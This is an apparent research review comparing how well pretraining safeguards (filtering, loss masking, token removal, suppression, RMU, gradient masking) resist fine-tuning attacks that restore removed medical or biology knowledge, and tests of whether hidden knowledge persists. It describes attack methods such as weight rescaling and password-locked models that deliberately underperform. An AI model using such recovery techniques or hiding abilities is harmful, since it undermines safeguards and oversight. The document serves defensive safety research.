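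### Model size and the shape of recovery

Rathi and Radford repeated the attack at every model size and expressed the fine-tuning needed to restore the ability as a share of pretraining compute. The share fell for every method as models grew. It fell fastest for RMU, so the gap between RMU and the filtering methods widened with scale.

A falling share doesn't mean that larger models need less fine-tuning text. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text roughly proportional to its size, about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, fine-tuning on T tokens therefore costs this share of pretraining compute:

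share = T / (20N)

If T stayed the same at every size, the share would still fall 30-fold between the smallest and largest models. The comparison between methods is more reliable because models of the same size have the same denominator, so RMU did become less effective relative to filtering.

The loss curves during fine-tuning also differed in shape. The RMU model started with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times that of the token-removal model. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.5, so the RMU model was hardly better than random. But its loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps. The models trained on filtered data started much lower and improved gradually.

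The loss before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists fine-tuning. The RMU model looked the safest of the four by that measure, but its missing ability was the easiest to restore.

### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi asked whether developers could make recovery slower than filtering alone does. Their method, DETER, adds active suppression to pretraining:

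1. A classifier ranks documents by how medical they are, and the developers remove the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens are gone.
2. The model trains in the ordinary way on what remains.
3. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step on the most medical of the removed documents, in the direction that makes its predictions worse.

The extra steps add about 2% to the cost of training. In each of them, the training software minimises log p(x_i | x_<i), the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. This pushes much harder than the unlikelihood loss that Wang and colleagues used, −log(1 − p), once a word is already improbable. Write z for the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The slopes of the two losses are:

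reversed loss: ∂(log p)/∂z = 1 − p

unlikelihood loss: ∂(−log(1 − p))/∂z = p

When p is 0.001, the reversed loss has a slope of 0.999 and the unlikelihood loss has a slope of 0.001. Suppression therefore keeps pushing down medical words that already have a very low probability. Glarou and Jaggi also tried stopping once a token's probability fell below that of uniform guessing, but this gave a worse trade-off between resistance and general ability.

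They trained models at four sizes and fine-tuned each on PubMed three times, with the data in a different order each time. The table gives the average number of tokens needed to reach parity, in millions.

| Model size | Document filtering | RMU after document filtering | Token removal | Suppression with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
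| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, undoing suppression took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering and 9 times as much as undoing token removal. Suppression's advantage grew with scale, but at the largest size Glarou and Jaggi weakened the suppression and hid more tokens in the removal condition, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Suppression also raised the loss on biology questions less than removal did at that size, by 0.59 compared with 1.01.

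This experiment has no loss-masked model, so it doesn't test context-only exposure. The suppressed model reads medical documents with a reversed loss on every word, so nothing rewards it for using medical words to predict others. The experiment does show that a model can read medical text during training and still be slow to recover if the training works against learning from that text.

RMU seems to do better here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment, where it was easier to undo than document filtering. This is probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU on top of filtering.

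In Glarou and Jaggi's 1.03-billion-parameter model, undoing token removal took 2.2 times as much text as undoing document filtering, compared with 8.7 times in Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter model. Model size may explain part of the difference, since token removal's advantage in the table grows with scale. The document filters also differed, and a stricter one leaves less for token removal to improve on. Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance missed medical documents against wrongly removed ones. Glarou and Jaggi set theirs to catch as many medical documents as possible. It removed 99% of them in a test, but it discarded more non-medical text than medical.

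The masked model's advantage over document filtering was measured against a less thorough filter. Against one that catches 99% of medical documents, the masked model, which reads all of them as context, might have a smaller advantage or none.

### Small amounts of text and incomplete recovery

Fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, the length of a short novel, was enough to bring the largest document-filtered model level with the baseline. The suppressed model needed about 20 times as much, or 0.01% of the text it had trained on. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small and that every method failed within them. Anyone able to fine-tune a model at all could do this much training.

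But models that matched the baseline's loss on PubMed were still worse than the baseline at answering medical questions. For the three smaller sizes, Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions before fine-tuning and again when the models' PubMed loss matched the baseline's. The table shows how much higher this loss on correct answers was than the baseline's for the models with 521 million parameters.

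| Condition | PubMed tokens to parity | Excess loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Excess loss on medical answers at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| RMU after document filtering | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token removal | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Suppression with document filtering | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 |

An excess loss of 1.54 means the document-filtered model gave each token of a correct answer, on average, about a fifth of the probability the baseline gave it. For token removal and suppression, the figure was about a tenth. The document-filtered model's answers were slightly worse at parity than before fine-tuning. Its loss on general questions also rose a little, so fine-tuning on research articles may have made it worse at answering short questions on any subject.

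The choice of text probably explains much of this. The unfiltered baseline trained on educational web pages, which mostly don't read like research articles. The attacked model trained on PubMed, so it could catch up partly by learning how research articles are written, without learning all the medicine the baseline knew. Rathi and Radford used the same kinds of text for training and fine-tuning, so the same concern applies to their ratios. They didn't report how well the masked model answered medical questions once it reached parity.

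Longer fine-tuning also changes how effective suppression appears. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models well past parity, to 8 million tokens for the 521-million-parameter model and 16 million for the 1.03-billion-parameter model. By the end, models trained with token removal and suppression were about equally bad at medical questions, and both were still worse than models trained with document filtering. The ninefold difference in tokens needed to reach parity did not appear in medical question answering, which an attacker would probably care about more.

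### A longer attack on a larger model

*Deep Ignorance* tests document filtering against an attack that uses far more text. Researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtering targeted biology that could serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

The researchers used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. The strong filter removed any training document that contained at least two of these terms. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final stage of pretraining to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

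The attackers then fine-tuned the models twice through on the same scientific documents and tested the models on questions about the subject. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because always picking the longest answer had scored 46% on the original test. They also ran a version of the test that never showed the model the choices and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

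The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens. The researchers report that this is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training can withstand. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's hidden states on unwanted text, much as RMU does. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models' scores.

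Even so, the researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount, since someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power, and point out that the documents and questions used in these tests cost over $200,000 to produce. The need for data would protect a masked model too, but less so if masking cuts the amount needed to a quarter of what removal would require, as Rathi and Radford's ratio suggests.

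Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract. A masked model may be at least as vulnerable to this attack, because it was trained to use harmful words as context.

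Related text can help an attacker even when its facts are wrong. In an attempt to improve on filtering, the researchers mixed deliberately false versions of the scientific documents into the final stage of training. The false documents seemed to slow the attack slightly, but fine-tuning on them often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Masked text is usually accurate, so it could give a model the same familiarity and some correct associations.

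These results concern knowledge, and the results for harmful behaviour are different. The same researchers attacked models from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered general harmful content, and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering protects against precise facts that appear in few documents, but not against tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. If so, any treatment of toxic text, including masking, may add little resistance.

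### Masking gradients instead of losses

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested selective gradient masking, whose name is easily confused with loss masking. The method reserves a small part of the network for the target domain, trains that part on the unwanted text and deletes it at the end.

In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's other main component. When the model read an article labelled as biology, they calculated the ordinary loss on every word, including the biological ones. They then set the gradient to zero for all weights outside the reserved part:

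gradient for reserved weights = ∂L/∂w

gradient for all other weights = 0

The researchers switched off the reserved part of the network while training on a sample of articles labelled as being about other subjects, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained the whole network on the remaining articles.

Loss masking removes the loss on the harmful words, but they still serve as context for predicting the permitted words around them, and the losses on those permitted words can change any weight in the model. Selective gradient masking keeps the loss on every word in a labelled article but lets it change only weights that the developers will delete. The remaining weights therefore receive no direct training from the labelled text, either as something to predict or as context.

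The method also works well when some labels are missing. In a test on stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The model ended up with about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from just under a million tokens. Most of what it learned from the unlabelled stories had apparently gone into the reserved part. Loss masking has no reserved part, so the whole model learns to predict any harmful word the classifier misses.

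For the recovery test, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target domain. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak document filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text.

| Condition | Fine-tuning steps to parity | Biology tokens to parity |
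|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak document filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict document filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Undoing selective gradient masking took seven times as much biology text as undoing RMU, and about as much as undoing strict filtering. Masking preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than strict filtering, which had completely removed articles on them. Its main drawback was a loss of general ability equivalent to giving up about 5% of the training compute.

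Part of the model's resistance may come from that loss of general ability, since a weaker model might learn anything more slowly. To check, the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In the later stages of fine-tuning, its recovery matched that of the equivalent model with the weak filter. The method therefore seems to resist fine-tuning about as well as document filtering does, while tolerating labelling errors better. We can infer little about loss masking from it, because it prevents the labelled text from training the weights that remain.

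### Why the budgets don't share a scale

With document filtering, Glarou and Jaggi's model of 224 million parameters reached parity after 0.12 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues' model of 254 million parameters, trained with the weak filter, needed 85 million, about 700 times as many, although the models are similar in size. Several differences between the experiments contribute to this gap.

The amount of fine-tuning needed depends partly on the baseline that the attacked model has to match. Shilov and colleagues' baseline was trained and tested on Wikipedia, so an attacked model couldn't catch up just by learning the style of the test. In the PubMed experiments, the baseline didn't have this advantage. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia baseline's 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Recovery after weak filtering took more than 60% of that amount of biology text.

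The number of tokens needed to restore the ability also depends on the attack. The PubMed attacks used the fastest learning rate found for each model. A less thorough search will give higher counts, which make a safeguard look stronger. The number of tokens per step also limits how low a count can be measured. One step of Shilov and colleagues' attack used 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice what Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model needed in total.

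The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, can also affect how many fine-tuning tokens are needed. At 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens with one optimizer and 0.27 million with another. They used each optimizer for both pretraining and the fine-tuning attack, so the difference may have come from either stage.

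Dividing by the amount of text needed to undo a reference method such as RMU doesn't make results from different experiments comparable. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU in Rathi and Radford's experiment, at least 6.5 times as much in Shilov and colleagues', and about two thirds as much in Glarou and Jaggi's, where RMU was used in addition to filtering. It is also unreliable to multiply ratios from different experiments, such as by applying Rathi and Radford's figure for masking to Glarou and Jaggi's token counts.

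*Deep Ignorance* uses a test of factual questions to measure how much fine-tuning the models withstood. It doesn't report how many tokens the models need to reach the baseline's loss. The 305 million tokens also include repetition, because the attackers used every document twice.

Changing the attack can even reverse which model learns faster within a single experiment. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of the weights in the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. This rescaling leaves a model's answers unchanged but alters how quickly it learns during fine-tuning. In a short attack, the rescaled filtered model did about as well on its training questions as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the original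 filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker takes rescaling into account.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. The attack lasted 293 updates, compared with up to 10,000 steps in the original experiment, and they ran it with only three random seeds. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model averaged 54% correct and the unfiltered model 60%, so some of the gap may have remained. But the result shows that a token count depends on the attack as well as on what the model knows, and that an attacker may find a faster method than the experimenters did. Rathi and Radford varied the learning rate and one other setting for each model, but didn't try this kind of rescaling. A better attack could make the gap between masking and removal smaller or larger than 4.3.

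The table brings the recovery experiments together. Token counts and ratios are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Conditions | Measure | Result | Includes context-only exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | RMU, document filtering, loss masking, token removal | PubMed tokens to the baseline's loss, with RMU set to 1 | 1, 1.5, 3 and 13 | Yes, under loss masking |
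| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters | Document filtering, RMU after filtering, token removal, suppression with filtering | PubMed tokens to the baseline's loss | 0.10, 0.15, 0.23 and 2.09 million | No |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | Document filtering, circuit breaking, both together | Fine-tuning withstood on a test of biology questions | Up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens with filtering | No |
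| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | RMU, weak and strict document filtering, selective gradient masking | Biology tokens to the baseline's loss | 13, 85, 92 and 92 million | No |
| Rosati and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Document filtering and unfiltered baseline, with and without rescaled weights | Accuracy during a 293-update attack | Rescaling removed or reversed the filtered model's advantage on training questions | No |

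## Whether recovery reveals stored ability or quick learning

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, undoing loss masking took less than a quarter as much medical text as undoing token removal. Fine-tuning both brings out what a model already knows and teaches it new things. So the masked model may have stored medical facts as it read them, or it may only have learned faster during fine-tuning on the PubMed articles.

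Whether a model has stored a harmful procedure or only learns it quickly matters most when an attacker's own material is incomplete. If the model has stored the procedure, an attacker who fine-tunes it on half the steps might recover the rest from the weights. If the model only learns quickly, the attacker has to supply every step.

Accuracy and loss curves can't separate the two cases. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out, a latent ability and a missing one can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data. Some of the early gain may come only from learning the format of the answers. The paper proposes measuring how much information fine-tuning adds to the model:

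EDL = Σ (loss_i − final loss)

Here loss_i is the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, and the final loss is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is roughly the area between the learning curve and its final level. If a few examples bring the loss down to that level, the sum is small and the model probably had most of the ability already. But the sum can also be small if the ability is a simple rule, because the model may learn it from one example. Nobody seems to have calculated this sum for a masked model.

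### An ability known to be present

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities by training models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned these models on good solutions, without the password, and tested them on other problems.

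For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single solution was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one type of mathematics problem also restored performance on the others, even when each type had its own password.

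Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their masked models to do the tasks well, and the models kept doing them well whenever the password was present. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the hidden ability easier to bring out than one hidden another way.

The researchers examined part of this problem with small transformers that applied a series of functions to four digits. Some models learned the whole task before being locked, while others trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Both groups had the ability, so the amount of data needed depends partly on how a model acquired it. A model that recovers slowly may therefore still have the ability, and the fourfold gap between masking and removal isn't large enough to show that only one of those models had it.

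### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that a model shouldn't be able to pass through quick learning. They made a model unlearn a set of facts that couldn't be worked out from one another, then fine-tuned it on some of them and asked it about the rest. The fine-tuning text doesn't contain the tested facts, so if the model answers much better than chance, the answers must already have been in its weights.

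Their main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and questions from WMDP, from which they had removed overlapping items. Each run used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. The model unlearned the facts from ordinary prose, but the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions, so the result didn't depend on one particular wording. Deeb and Roger scored each method by its recovery rate:

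recovery rate = A_unlearned / A_original

The rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, so the methods had hidden most of the facts without removing them. This result is for settings that mostly preserved the model's other knowledge.

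The result was different for birth years of invented people, which the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%. Guessing among four options would give at least 25%, so the test recovered very little after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easy to reverse, and they recommend testing facts from pretraining. For the same reason, a test of masking should put the masked facts in the pretraining text.

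Because the birthdays were invented, Deeb and Roger could also run a control with a model that had never seen them. They fine-tuned it on most of the birthdays and asked about the others. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above chance, so training on some of the birthdays did little to help it answer questions about the rest.

A low score after fine-tuning doesn't prove the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, relearning some facts might not uncover the others. They built a difficult case in which the first half of a model's layers stored birthdays and the second half learned to hide only certain people's birthdays. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect fairly selective hiding.

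### Later uses and a serious objection

Other researchers have since used the test on newer unlearning methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at points where their accuracy before the attack is nearly equal, because a large rise may only reflect a low starting accuracy. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an unlearned model on two of five topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps and only 9 after 1,000. The test therefore does not always produce recovery rates as high as those in the original study.

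Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, question whether the facts in such tests are independent. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU's invented authors existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about those authors and tested it on held-out questions. Its accuracy on these rose significantly, although it couldn't have stored anything about the authors beforehand. The researchers attribute the rise to regularities in the dataset. The questions cover 200 authors with ten questions each, so some training questions may also have given clues to the held-out ones, unless the split kept all the questions about each author together.

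Including a model that never read the facts is useful because an experimenter could otherwise mistake a model's use of patterns in the questions for stored knowledge.

Feng and colleagues also found that recovery tends to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning data has the same format as the unlearning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the overlooked cause of recovery from harmless text. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, fine-tuning on text that didn't contain the answers still partly reversed unlearning. The reversal was greater when the text overlapped more with what the model had unlearned.

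Such recovery can still be good evidence of storage if the fine-tuning text is too short to teach the answers. Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model that was fine-tuned on five samples of text the developers had meant it to keep, too little to supply the answers to more than a thousand hazardous biology questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

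### What the test would show for masked facts

Suppose a developer invents 1,000 beetles and randomly assigns each one to feed on oak, pine, birch or willow. The developer trains three models on text that repeatedly states where each beetle feeds (the Velm beetle, for example, on pine), but masks the loss on those statements for the first model, deletes the statements for the second, and leaves them unmasked for the third. An experimenter then fine-tunes all three models on questions about 500 of the beetles and tests them on the other 500.

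| Model | The 500 beetles used in fine-tuning | Held-out beetles, if masking stores facts | Held-out beetles, if masking only speeds up learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Loss masking | 99% | 70% | 25% |
| Statements deleted | 99% | 25% | 25% |

All three models learn about the beetles in the fine-tuning text. The masked model might learn about them sooner whether it had stored the ability or was just learning quickly, so only its score on the held-out beetles can distinguish these explanations. A model that guessed would score 25% on 500 questions, give or take about four points, so a score of 70% would be clear evidence of storage.

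The experimenter could also estimate how many facts the masked model had stored. If it knows a share s of the held-out facts and guesses the others with success rate g, its accuracy a is:

a = s + (1 − s)g, so s = (a − g)/(1 − g)

With a = 0.70 and g = 0.25, s is 0.60. Here g is the score of the model trained without the statements. If that model could score 35% by using patterns in the questions, the estimate of s would fall to 0.54.

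The masked model may store little in this example, because training never rewards it for predicting "pine" after "Velm beetle". If the next sentence mentions needles, the model can predict "needles" from "pine" a few words earlier, without remembering the beetle. Training rewards memory only when another passage mentions the beetle and the needles but leaves out the tree. Real text about medicine contains many passages of this kind, and a classifier will leave parts of them unmasked. A test with isolated invented facts could therefore underestimate what a model stores from real text.

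No published study seems to have run the held-out-facts test on a loss-masked model. Rathi and Radford measured loss on PubMed articles that their models hadn't seen. But different articles on diabetes repeat many of the same facts, so a model can improve on unseen articles by learning those facts from the fine-tuning text.

### Style and knowledge

This test doesn't work for style. Insults share a style, so a model that trains on 50 of them will get better at writing others even if it had stored none of them beforehand. Deeb and Roger see the same problem with skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent parts.

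Whether a model has stored a style may also matter less than whether it has stored a specific procedure, because it can learn most elements of a style from harmless text, which it can't do for a specific procedure.

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee studied how much a model's habits depend on the training examples that display them. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples, which made it behave more like an assistant. The seven habits included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to estimate how much each example contributed to a habit, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained the model again.

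For most habits, removing the examples credited with the habit reduced it no more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% most credited with that wording didn't make the model use it less. Training only on coding problems still produced most of the habits to some degree. Refusal was the clear exception. It became less common when the researchers removed the examples credited with it, and it didn't increase when they trained only on coding or reasoning problems.

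Their methods did work when a behaviour had an obvious source. In one check, a model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the half of the data that a language model judged most responsible for those answers reduced the rate to zero, while removing a random half reduced it only to 13.9%.

Rosser and Lee think that the model already had most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that fine-tuning brought them out together. Filtering was somewhat more effective when they started from a checkpoint saved before the model had trained on a large amount of assistant-like text. But they also think many unrelated examples might each teach the habits a little. Under either explanation, a model may still show a style after the most typical examples of it are removed from training.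 Rosser and Lee studied fairly harmless habits and deleted examples from fine-tuning, so they didn't test context-only exposure.

### Understanding without production

A study of pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, offers some support for the idea that a model can understand harmful text without being able to write it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model give harmful answers. They scored each weight w by

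I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting w to zero changes the loss by about −I(w), so a strongly negative score means that the weight helps the model write the answer. They pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those important for ordinary tasks. This affected no more than about one weight in 100,000.

The table shows the results for two of their models. The researchers started each response for the model so that it couldn't simply refuse.

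| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 14B, before | Qwen2.5 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

Pruning almost eliminated harmful answers, and the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the harm. But they became less precise at this, and the Llama model wrongly flagged almost a third of harmless requests as harmful.

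Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, which partly restored their ability to give harmful answers. A language model rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious user, on a scale of 1 to 10. The pruned models scored lower than unpruned models with the same fine-tuning, which had a median score of 9. Some of the pruned models' answers had the form of a harmful response but little usable content. When asked to develop a tool for writing fake reviews, one pruned model gave it a name and a one-sentence description, while the unpruned model listed its features.

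Thirty examples can't contain the information needed to answer such a wide range of requests, so the useful content that returned was probably already in the weights. The empty answers also show that a model can regain the style of harmful text without all of its substance, so measuring only style would overestimate the recovery.

These models were trained on ordinary data without loss masking, so the study doesn't show that masking produces the same separation. The separation also seems to depend on safety training. When the researchers allowed only a small loss of general ability, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the safety-trained Llama model but by 48% in the base version. They also couldn't separate factual knowledge from other abilities in the same way. Both limits may matter for a base model trained with loss masking, because it has had no safety training and its developer may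 be concerned mainly about factual knowledge.

### Why the masked model recovered sooner

One possible reason is familiarity with medical vocabulary. A model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, and it learns useful numbers mainly by reading the token in context. The removal model usually read a placeholder in place of "catheter", so fine-tuning had to teach it to represent the word. The masked model had already learned a representation of the word because that representation helped it predict later words. According to Yuan and colleagues, Kosireddy and Lucas found that the identity of masked text remains encoded in a model's hidden states.

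A model can be familiar with a word without knowing much about its meaning. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models could produce medical words that appeared in a prompt but almost always used them incorrectly. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. If vocabulary explains the gap, training the removal model on word-shuffled medical text should close much of it, since this would teach the model the words but few facts.

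The masked model may also have learned more about neighbouring subjects. It read biology in complete sentences, while the removal model read many of the same sentences with gaps. Better knowledge of cells and bacteria would make medical articles easier to learn from. If so, the masked model should also be quicker to learn newly invented medical facts, which it can't have stored. Familiar vocabulary would give it the same advantage, so an experiment with invented facts would distinguish quick learning from stored ability, but it wouldn't show whether the quick learning came from vocabulary or from knowledge of biology.

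If the masked model had stored medical facts, fine-tuning it on some of them should improve its answers about others that it had read only under the mask. A model that never read those facts shouldn't improve as much. Some weak evidence suggests that the masked model didn't store much. After extensive training on general multiple-choice questions, Rathi and Radford's masked model still scored around chance on two of the three medical tests. In contrast, a much smaller amount of related text restored most of what RMU had hidden in the model that Feng and colleagues cite. But that model was larger and had learned the subject in the ordinary way, and Rathi and Radford's questions may have been too far from medicine to bring out specific medical knowledge.
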